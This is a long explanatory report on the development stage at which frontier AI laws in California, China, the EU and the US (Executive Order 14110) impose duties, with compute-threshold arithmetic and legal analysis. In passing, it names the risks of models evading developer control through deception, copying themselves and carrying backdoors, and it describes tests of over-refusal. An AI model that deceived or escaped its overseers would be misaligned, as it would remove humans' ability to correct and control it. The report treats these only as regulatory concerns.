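# At which stage of development frontier AI laws impose their duties

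## The stages of a frontier model's life and how a law attaches a duty to one

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which lawyers and researchers call frontier models. These models can write, program and reason across many subjects, and a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of the leading ones. Since 2022, China, the European Union, South Korea and several American states have adopted rules that apply to these models. The rules have different aims. California's statute, for example, addresses the risk that a model helps somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without human supervision, or evades its developer's control.

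The rules also start to apply at different times. A developer may have to notify the government while it is still planning to train a model, or it may have no duties until a customer first uses the model. Much can happen between those two points, and some models never reach a customer. Comparing the rules requires a common list of the stages in a model's life and a way to break a legal duty into its parts.

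### From plan to operation

A model's life starts with *planning and securing compute*. The developer decides how large the model will be and how much data it will learn from, then buys or rents the chips. It knows roughly how much computation training will take before training begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the EU AI Act, advise developers to make this estimate during planning. At this stage, a regulator could learn the size and date of the planned run, the security around it, and the developer's forecast of the model's capabilities, but couldn't test the model because it doesn't exist yet.

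*Pre-training* is the main training run, in which chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a very large body of text and other data well. The Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of this run and ignores any smaller experimental runs that may precede it. At this stage a regulator could know how much computation the developer has used and how intermediate versions of the model score on tests.

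*Post-training* turns the raw model into something people can use. The developer trains the model further on chosen examples, rewards it for good answers (reinforcement learning), and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Test results start to matter at this stage because the further training can bring out skills that the raw model showed only poorly.

The next stage is *internal use*, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as access and use exclusively within the organisation that built the system. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may let it change company code or launch new training runs, which no outside customer's chatbot can do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use their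 most capable models in this way to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Regulators depend on what the company chooses or is required to disclose. Kwon and Casper point out that the usual outside signals (user complaints, researchers' analyses, press coverage) do not exist at this stage.

In *testing by outsiders*, the developer gives selected third parties, such as a government institute or a specialist company, access to the model so they can look for dangerous capabilities. Their findings may be the first a regulator gets from anyone other than the developer, but the developer decides which version they test and how much access they have.

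At *release*, customers get access to the model through an app, a programming interface, or a download of its parameters. A regulator can now try the model as anyone else can. *Later modification* soon follows, when the developer updates the model or connects it to new tools, or another company trains a copy further. What the regulator learned earlier then becomes outdated, often without the regulator knowing. *Operation after release* continues over the same period, as people find uses that nobody tested, and some of those uses go wrong. This is the only stage at which a regulator has a record of what happened among the public rather than a forecast.

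These stages can overlap. A developer can start using a model internally before post-training ends and continue long after release. Kwon and Casper add that an in-house system has no release schedule, so the developer can retrain it and connect it to other systems continuously, with no natural checkpoint for an assessment. They trace the practice of attaching duties at market entry to product regulation, which assumes that a firm develops a product before selling it and that the danger arises outside the firm. That assumption fits ordinary consumer products better than it fits a model that helps to build its own successor.

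### Four parts of a duty

"When does the law apply?" is several questions, which can have different answers. Any legal duty has a person it covers, a trigger (the fact or event that makes the duty apply), a deadline for performing it, and a consequence for failing to perform it.

Take the transparency report in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53:

- It covers any "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Operations that the person intends to use count too.
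- The trigger is deployment of a new frontier model or of a substantially modified one. To deploy means to make the model available to a third party, other than mainly for developing or evaluating it, so outside testing before release does not set off the duty.
- The developer must publish the report before it deploys the model or at the same time.
- A breach can cost up to one million dollars per violation, but only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only a "large" frontier developer is liable to it: one whose revenue, with its affiliates, exceeded 500 million dollars in the preceding calendar year.

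Suppose a start-up with 50 million dollars in revenue begins a training run in March and intends to take it past 10^26 operations. It uses the finished model in-house over the summer and opens it to customers in November. From March, SB 53 covers the start-up, which must, for example, tell its risk staff about their rights as whistleblowers and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to publish its first report until November, and it would never have to publish that report if it kept the model in-house for good. If it releases the model without the report, it breaks the law, but its revenue is too small for the Act's civil penalty to apply.

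A statute can apply from the start of training but require a report only at release. Much confusion about these laws comes from thinking that these two facts contradict each other.

The timing of a deadline relative to its trigger also varies. A developer must have the transparency report ready by the time the triggering event occurs. It must report a critical safety incident, one of four kinds of serious event that SB 53 lists, within 15 days of discovering it. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks of internal use every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

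Triggers also differ in whether outsiders can observe them. A release is public, but a developer crosses a compute threshold inside a data centre, and "discovery" of an incident depends on what a company's staff know. In both of those cases, the regulator relies on the developer to report that the trigger has occurred. The California Legislature evidently saw this difficulty with its own definitions. It instructed the state's Department of Technology, which must recommend updates to them every year, to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

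### Training compute

Several of the laws use training compute to identify the models they target. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is easily confused with the speed that chip makers advertise, which is measured in operations per second and often abbreviated as FLOPS.

Legislators like training compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it in advance. It combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number, according to the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, an April 2025 draft that the Commission's July guidelines replaced. The draft acknowledged that this number is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to reach frontier capability while staying under a threshold.

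For a standard language model the guidelines give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that developers split text into. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about twice as many, or four more.

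A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 40 trillion tokens gives:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is above California's threshold of 10^26 and twelve times the EU's threshold of 10^25, above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The approximation suits dense models, which use every parameter to process each token. Many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those P should be the number of active parameters, as the AI Office's draft noted.

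Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can depend on which computation is counted. Under the Commission's guidelines, the total includes pre-training, later fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic training data, including data the developer discards. It excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the developer uses to train a smaller one. That last exclusion is large for a company that builds its products this way. Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but the law gives no further detail.

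The Commission accepts an estimate within 30% of the reported figure. For the model above, the true total could be between 0.84 × 10^26 and 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP. That whole range is above the EU's threshold, but it includes California's, so the margin could determine whether SB 53 covers the model. SB 53 doesn't specify how to estimate the total or how much error is allowed.

When a training run crosses a compute threshold depends on the hardware. The guidelines calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the duration of use in seconds, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that speed achieved in practice. We assume 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, and 40% utilisation. That peak is about the speed of Nvidia's H100, which the Commission puts at 989 trillion operations a second. The Commission's examples assume 50% utilisation, so 40% is slightly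 cautious.

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

At that rate, the run passes 10^25 after 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. It passes 10^26 after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and reaches its full 1.2 × 10^26 after about 35 days. With 50% utilisation, it would pass 10^25 after roughly 2.3 days and 10^26 after roughly 23 days.

The same run crosses the European threshold in its first week and the Californian one when it is mostly over. A deadline set a few weeks after the crossing could fall in the middle of training or well after it ends. With ten times as many chips, the run would pass 10^26 in under three days, so for a developer of that size it would make little practical difference whether a duty starts when training begins or when the run crosses the threshold.

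### The case for early duties and for late ones

The main argument for early duties is that a model can cause harm before release. A model in internal use may have weaker safeguards and wider permissions than the versions customers use, and thieves can steal its parameters before launch. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear inspectors and drug regulators start work long before anything reaches the public. Once strangers have downloaded a model's parameters, the developer cannot recall the copies, so a duty that first applies at release comes too late to prevent it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore proposes that companies first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and perhaps in time wait for approval. The main argument for late duties is that before training,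 nobody has measured the model's capabilities or seen how people use it, so a risk assessment is largely guesswork. A duty on training also burdens experiments that will never become products. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Legislators face a related problem when they decide whether to act at all, because premature rules may entrench bad policy and delay may leave society exposed. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call this an evidence dilemma. The arguments for early and late duties are partly compatible because different duties require different information. A notice of a planned run requires only a compute estimate, which the developer already has, whereas a useful risk assessment requires a model to test. The serious disagreement is about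 whether a developer should have to argue for a model's safety, or wait for permission, before the model exists.

### The rules and their present status

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted frontier laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Connecticut has adopted a narrower measure on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to a summary of Tam, *United States*. As of 29 November, no federal statute overrode the state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision on 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

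| Rule | Date | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's filing rules for algorithms and generative AI services | 2022 and 2023 | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | August 2024 | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | Voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
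| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Effective January 2026 | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Signed, not yet in force; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 2026 | Enacted; independent audits begin in 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Voluntary |
| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 2026 | Proposed |

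## China's filing and security assessment before public release, from 2022

China's rules are the oldest in that table, and they do not use training compute. Their main duties apply when a company offers people in mainland China a service that can influence public opinion, regardless of how capable the underlying model is. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the system with its provincial offices. The central duty is *filing* (备案, *bei'an*), in which the company gives the regulator prescribed information about an algorithm or AI service and receives a number in return.

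### Three sets of rules

The first set of rules took effect on 1 March 2022 and governs algorithms that rank news feeds, search results and videos, though its definition also covers algorithms that generate content. Article 24, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that can shape what people think or get them to act together. Their providers must file within 10 working days of starting the service, giving their name, the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment report. If the filing is complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number.

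If the provider and the regulator both used all their time, the process would end eight weeks after launch, so under this text filing records a service that is already running. A provider that fails to file can expect a warning and an order to correct the failure. It faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only if it refuses or the case is serious.

The second set of rules took effect on 10 January 2023 and deals with "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for techniques that generate or alter text, speech, images and video. The definition includes question-and-answer dialogue, so the rules already covered chatbots. According to AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an archived translation, companies that supply the technology for somebody else's service must file too. A provider must also carry out a security assessment when it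 puts online a new product or function that can influence opinion.

App stores must check these assessments and filings, and refuse or remove apps that break the rules. This matters more than the fines. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (a first analysis of the filing and assessment requirements), by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun (解 and 赵, 2023). The operator told the developers that their apps lacked the licences needed to operate in China, and referred them to the deep synthesis rules.

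The third set, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, came into force on 15 August 2023. Article 6 of the CAC's April draft, in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), required every provider to submit a security assessment and file before serving the public. Article 17 of the final text, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires both only of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", and it omits the word "before". For the filing procedure, it refers to the 2022 provisions, which give providers 10 working days from launch to file.

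Article 17, read literally, doesn't require a company to file before it launches. In practice companies do, because of how the procedure works.

The final Measures also dropped the fine set out in the draft. Article 21 relies on the penalties in other statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law, which China has since amended. Where those statutes set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

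### Research and internal use

Article 2 limits the Measures to companies that use generative AI to "provide services to the public" in mainland China. It expressly excludes companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop and use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public".

In DigiChina's English version, the draft applied to "the research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as to public services. The Chinese sentence is less clear because it puts developing, using and serving the public into a single clause. One could read it as covering only those who develop or use a product in order to serve the public. The final text removes this ambiguity. Three other Han Kun lawyers, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and development"), attribute the change to public comments on the draft. They expected it to considerably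 reduce the burden on developers during research and to reassure companies that wanted to use generative AI for their own office work.

If the start-up from the previous section were in Shanghai, it would have nothing to file under the Measures when it began training in March, however large the run. Nor would it have to file during its summer of in-house use, even if it used the model to write its own code. It would never have to file the model if it never opened it to the public. The Measures contain no explicit rule for a company that already runs a public chatbot and keeps a stronger model for internal use. But since they apply to the provision of public services, the stronger model seems to fall outside them too.

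The rules also cover training once a company decides to launch. Article 7 requires providers to use lawful sources of data in pre-training and later training, to respect intellectual property, and to obtain consent for personal information or have another legal ground for using it. Article 8 requires clear rules and quality checks for data labeling. These duties apply only to "providers", meaning those who offer a service, so a laboratory that offers none is exempt from them. A company that plans to launch has to comply while it trains the model, because it can't easily fix the training data just before release. Inspectors can ask where the data came from and how the algorithm works.

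### From self-assessment to public listing

A chatbot provider may face two filings with similar names. Algorithm filing dates from 2022 and is due within 10 working days after the service starts. Generative AI filing, often called large-model filing, grew out of Article 17 of the Measures. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局), treats them as separate procedures and describes large-model filing as a filing for going online (上线备案).

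*China's AI Landscape*, Qian's study of more than 6,000 registry records, says without qualification that since 2023 developers have had to file all public-facing models before launch. The app store checks help explain this, because a right to file after launch is of little use to a company if no store will carry its app without the paperwork.

The generative AI filing goes roughly like this:

1. The company assesses its own training data, model and safeguards. For this it builds a list of blocked keywords and several sets of test questions, and it records the results.
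2. It submits the file to the internet regulator's office in its province.
3. Reviewers can test the service themselves. The methods in the national standard have an evaluator open the service's interface and type in test questions, which before launch means working through a test account.
4. The provincial office passes the file up to the CAC for national review.
5. If the service passes, the CAC gives it a number and adds it to a public list. The provider must display the name of the model and its number in the product.

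The requirement is formally a filing rather than a licence. Under the 2022 provisions, the regulator issues a filing number once the documents are complete, and the Measures mention administrative permits separately. But a company that must pass a review before launch will see little difference between the two.

Registration (登记) is the lighter route, for apps and functions that directly call an already filed model, usually through an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another's model. The local office handles it. A travel app that sends its users' questions to a filed chatbot model registers, while a company that trains its own model or fine-tunes somebody else's goes through full filing. Sabio (2026), in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by a consultancy for foreign companies, also puts models that a company deploys independently under full filing. Qian instead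 groups unmodified open-source models on a company's own servers with apps that use an API. The CAC's wording covers calling a filed model "through an API or other means", so it is unclear which reading is correct.

The latest official announcement, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (20 November 2026), reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration by 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. Filings therefore rose by 497 in ten months, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

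Very few of these 1,245 services can run on a frontier model of their own. The list is also a poor guide to how capable the filed models are, because it mostly leaves out new versions. Qian found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two quite different models, share a single entry, and that only a few developers ever refiled after an update. The November announcement similarly reports 133 new filings for September and October but a change to the details of only one existing filing. A developer can thus replace the model behind a filed service with a much stronger one, and the change may not appear on the public list.

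### The numerical tests

The Measures don't explain how to carry out a security assessment. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, provided that detail in February 2024 in *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (Basic security requirements for generative AI services). 贾 points out in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, a policy paper for a Tsinghua University research centre, that this was a technical document without binding force. Its effect depended on how regulators, developers and outside evaluators chose to use it.

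A national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a full translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but it is described in its introduction as supporting filing, registration and testing. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

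The standard lists 31 risks and sets these minimum samples and pass rates:

| What the evaluator checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data (text, images and so on) | 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% free of listed risks |
| The model's answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% free of listed risks |
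| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The company draws these questions from banks it writes itself. The main bank must hold at least 2,000 questions and the two refusal banks at least 500 each, and the company must update all three at least once a month. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated every week. Before the company collects data from any source, it must sample that source, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". This check comes before pre-training, earlier than almost any other requirement in the Chinese rules.

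The test in the last row of the table checks for overblocking. A model that refused everything would easily pass the other two tests of its answers, so the standard also requires models to answer ordinary questions about topics such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religious beliefs.

Providers must have a procedure for reassessing a model in-house after an important update. This partly makes up for the absence of refilings, although the company keeps the results to itself unless someone asks for them. In its introduction, CSET questions how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

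### Which risks the assessment covers

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, separatism, extremism, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as intellectual property infringement, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation and privacy breaches. The remaining two, inaccuracy and unreliability, matter for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

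Almost all of this concerns the content of a model's answers. The list has no item for help with biological or chemical weapons, for cyberattacks, or for a model that escapes its developer's control, which are the central risks in California's SB 53. A reviewer could object to a recipe for a nerve agent, since it might count as "endangering national security" or as content that other laws prohibit. But the list does not require a company to write any questions about such recipes, or to test whether its model can break into a computer network when given the tools.

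Just adding an item on weapons would not change much, because the pass marks apply to the average across all questions. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a risk in one of the smaller groups needs only 20 questions. A model that gave dangerous answers to all 20 and clean answers to the rest would score 99%, and the pass mark is 90%. Even a risk that the standard treats as among the most serious needs only 20 of the 500 questions in the refusal bank. A model that answered all 20 and refused the rest would still pass, with a refusal rate of 96%. Averaging is tolerable for insults or factual errors, where harm grows with the number of bad answers. For weapons, a single useful answer may be enough to cause serious harm, so a test would have to be scored on the worst answer.

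The standard does contain some more widely useful security measures. Developers must inspect models for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off), audit their software for vulnerabilities, and separate the computers that train a model from those that serve its users. These measures would make it harder to tamper with a model or access it without permission, but they don't require developers to measure how much harm malicious people could do with it.

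### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The most recent addition, in force since 15 July 2026, is a set of rules on services that interact with users in a human-like way. The CAC's November announcement already includes one such service among the new filings. A third group of Han Kun lawyers, 解, 任 and 周 (2026), trace the regime from the algorithm provisions of 2022 to these rules in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (an overview of China's AI regulations), and consider its basic shape complete. Like the earlier rules, the new ones apply to a type of service rather than a level of capability.

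DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers release their models' parameters for download. The Measures don't mention this kind of release, and they define a provider as someone who uses generative AI to provide a service, including through a programming interface. A company that downloads such a model, fine-tunes it and opens it to the Chinese public clearly has to file. The text of the Measures doesn't settle whether the original developer must also file if it only uploads the files and runs no service of its own.

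## United States training-run reports under Executive Order 14110, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were training the largest models or planning to, whether or not they ever offered those models to the public. This reporting duty began earlier in a model's development than the duties in China's Interim Measures, which had taken effect two and a half months before. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so none of the duties described here is in force.

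An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can impose duties on private companies only if a statute gives the president that power, and much of the argument over this order was about whether any statute did.

### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2(a), as printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". "Dual-use" usually describes technology with both civilian and military applications. The order gave "dual-use foundation model" its own definition, with these elements:

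- The model learns from broad data, generally through self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model with these capabilities met the definition even if safeguards blocked their use, for example if it could explain how to make a nerve agent but refused to.

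Nobody can tell before training whether a model will meet the last element. The order therefore covered "potential" dual-use models and directed the Secretary to set technical conditions for which ones had to be reported. A compute threshold applied until the Secretary did so.

A covered company had to report on three subjects "on an ongoing basis". The first was any current or planned training, including how the company protected it against sophisticated attackers. The second was who owned and held the model's weights and how the company guarded them. The third was how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the company had done in response.

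The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. The order required companies only to report results, not to run tests, although a company with nothing to report could have expected questions. Twenty state attorneys general, who objected to the order in a letter to the Commerce Department, read it as requiring companies to run tests.

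The order also required any individual or company that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. This duty applied even to owners who had no plans to train a model themselves.

### The thresholds

The order's interim thresholds, and the changes that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, were as follows:

| | Order, October 2023 | Commerce proposal, September 2024 |
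|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster: theoretical peak speed | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster: network between machines | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
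| Cluster: location | A single data centre | No condition |

California's legislature used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53, which it passed after the order had ended.

Biological sequence data includes the sequences of DNA and proteins. Models trained on it are much smaller than chatbots but could help someone design a pathogen, which is presumably why their threshold is a thousand times lower. The cluster in the first section's example, which performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second in practice, would pass 10^23 operations in about 42 minutes.

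That cluster has a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, which is exactly the order's hardware threshold. The number of chips needed to reach it depends on how their speed is rated. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's analysis, rates Nvidia's H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second, which would put the threshold at about 50,500 chips. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that doubles the chip's rated speed by skipping parameters set to zero. Without sparsity, the speed is 989 trillion and the threshold rises to about 101,000 chips. The two words that Commerce added in 2024 settled which rating applies.

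The order's interim wording covered only clusters in a single data centre, so a company could stay below the cluster threshold by spreading its chips across two sites. Dropping the single-site requirement closed this more obvious gap.

The interim wording applied to any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, although the reports were supposed to cover planned training as well. Read literally, the wording excluded models that did not exist yet. Commerce's proposal avoided the problem by referring to training runs that a company was conducting or planned to conduct.

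### Whether the Defense Production Act could support the reports

The order cited the Defense Production Act of 1950 as its authority for these reports but did not name a provision. Commerce later relied on section 705, in Title VII, which lets the government collect information. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War to make sure the government could get the goods it needed for defence. The Act also lets the government put its own contracts ahead of other customers' orders (Title I) and spend money to expand production (Title III).

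Section 705 is broadly worded. It lets the president require from "any person" whatever reports are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. It also expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

Chilson (2024) made the most detailed objection in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to a House subcommittee. He was head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technology, but testified to his own views. He argued that the Defense Production Act exists to increase production in an emergency. In his view, the government normally uses section 705 to find out where industry needs more capacity, whereas this order added none and, if anything, discouraged companies from building large models. He also saw no emergency, because the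 United States already led the field, and he thought the word "ongoing" in the order suggested that the supposed emergency would never end. Congress was considering dozens of AI bills at the time, and he thought the president could not pre-empt its decision by citing a 1950 statute in general terms.

Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the subcommittee, called the use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal", according to the hearing record, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). The twenty attorneys general argued that the Act let the government promote production but not regulate a new technology. A policy brief from the Mercatus Center contrasted the order with earlier presidents' use of the Act in tangible supply and production crises. In his opening statement, Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, defended the order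 as good policy but did not address the legal question.

When Commerce proposed its rule in the Federal Register (2024), it argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI models and would need the most capable ones to stay competitive. It said the government therefore had to know how many companies could build such models, how reliable the models were, and how well their developers protected them from attack. The government also had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who used such models to develop weapons. On this view, the reports were a study of the industry that had to continue because the industry kept changing.

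The wording of section 705 resolves some of the objections. The power applies to "any person", so it doesn't depend on a government contract, which Chilson complained many of the companies might not have. The passage that Commerce quoted doesn't require an emergency or limit the government to a single round of questions.

The objection about purpose is harder to dismiss. Although a count of companies and clusters looks like an ordinary industry study, test results on biological weapons look more like safety regulation. Commerce could connect those results to the Act only by arguing that they would show where the defence industry needed investment. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, which helps Commerce, but a court could reasonably have accepted some of the reports and rejected others.

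The order left a precedent for applying the Defense Production Act to AI. According to an analysis of a later dispute between the government and Anthropic in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, Biden's use of the Act makes it harder to argue that the Act doesn't reach AI at all. The analysis distinguishes his use of Title VII from the much stronger powers of Title I and stresses that a particular demand can still be unlawful.

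### The survey of January 2024

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports. On 26 January, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use models. The bureau described this as a pilot survey in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

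The proposed rule confirms that the bureau received answers under section 4.2, but it doesn't name the companies or describe what they reported. Section 705 generally prohibits publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence.

In September 2024 the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds for models or clusters. It also noted that 10^26 operations was more than developers had used for "all or virtually all models in use". The companies' reports can therefore have covered few finished models, and at that point the scheme applied mostly to models that companies intended to build.

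### The proposed rule of September 2024

The bureau proposed a permanent reporting rule on 9 September 2024 and published the proposal two days later. The rule would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone in the United States. It had no revenue threshold, but the bureau expected only "well-resourced technology companies" to meet its technical thresholds.

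A company would have had to send a notice if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The steps were:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice of current activities and those planned for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answers to the bureau's questions | 30 calendar days after receiving them |
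| Correction of an incomplete notice or answer | 14 calendar days after the bureau points it out |
| Answers to further clarifying questions | 7 calendar days, with a possible extension |
| Confirmation that there is nothing to report | Each quarter, for seven quarters after the last activity |

The notice was a short email. Companies were to give the details in their answers to the bureau's questions, which had to cover the order's three subjects and could go beyond them. The bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year for all respondents, or about 333 hours each if there were 15.

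Suppose the rule had been in force and the start-up from the first section had planned to begin its training run on 1 March. If it had made that plan by 15 October, its notice that day would have had to include the run, because the six-month period extended to 15 April. Commerce would have known four and a half months in advance. If the company had made the plan in November, it would have reported the run on 15 January. If the bureau had then sent its questions promptly, the detailed answers would have been due in mid-February, still before training began.

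Notice of a plan made in February would not have been due until 15 April. On the cluster in the earlier example, the run would have passed 10^26 operations on about 30 March and finished in early April, so the first notice could have arrived after the model was complete. This gap matters less for a company that still needs to acquire 100,000 chips, because it usually has to arrange for them many months ahead, and acquiring the cluster would have required a separate notice. But a company that already owned the chips could have started a new run with little lead time.

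### Advance notice without approval

No duty in section 4.2(a) depended on release. When the start-up used its finished model in-house over the summer, the government could have asked about the security of the model's weights and the results of its red-team tests. Opening the model to customers in November would not have created any new duties under the section.

The cluster reports could also have helped the government check what developers told it. A cluster at the threshold, running at 40% of its peak speed for 90 days, performs about 3 × 10^26 operations, enough for three training runs above the model threshold. If its owner reported the hardware but no large run for several quarters, the bureau would have had good reason to ask how the chips were being used. They might have been serving customers or training many smaller models, so the comparison alone couldn't have shown that a run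 had gone unreported. Regulators that depend entirely on developers' own compute estimates can't make this comparison.

The scheme gave the government no power to act on an alarming report. A company needed no permission to start training or to release a model, and the order set no pass mark for the red-team tests. A company that reported that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon also had to describe any measures it had taken, but it could release the model the next day without breaching section 4.2. Because the section required companies to disclose information but not to prove that a model was safe, it doesn't fit the description that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave at the House hearing. He said the order treated AI services as "guilty until proven innocent".

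Reporting this information to the government also created security risks. Mace cited a warning from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the government would be compiling a "target list" for foreign spies and hackers. The reports would have shown where the largest clusters were and how companies protected their model weights, and the government had a poor record of keeping such data safe. The bureau acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

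### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The order also covered foreign developers who rent American chips. Sections 4.2(c) and (d) required Commerce to propose rules under which cloud companies would report to it when a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could assist in malicious cyber activity. The report would identify the customer and disclose that the training run existed. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to give the same information to their supplier and check their customers' identities.

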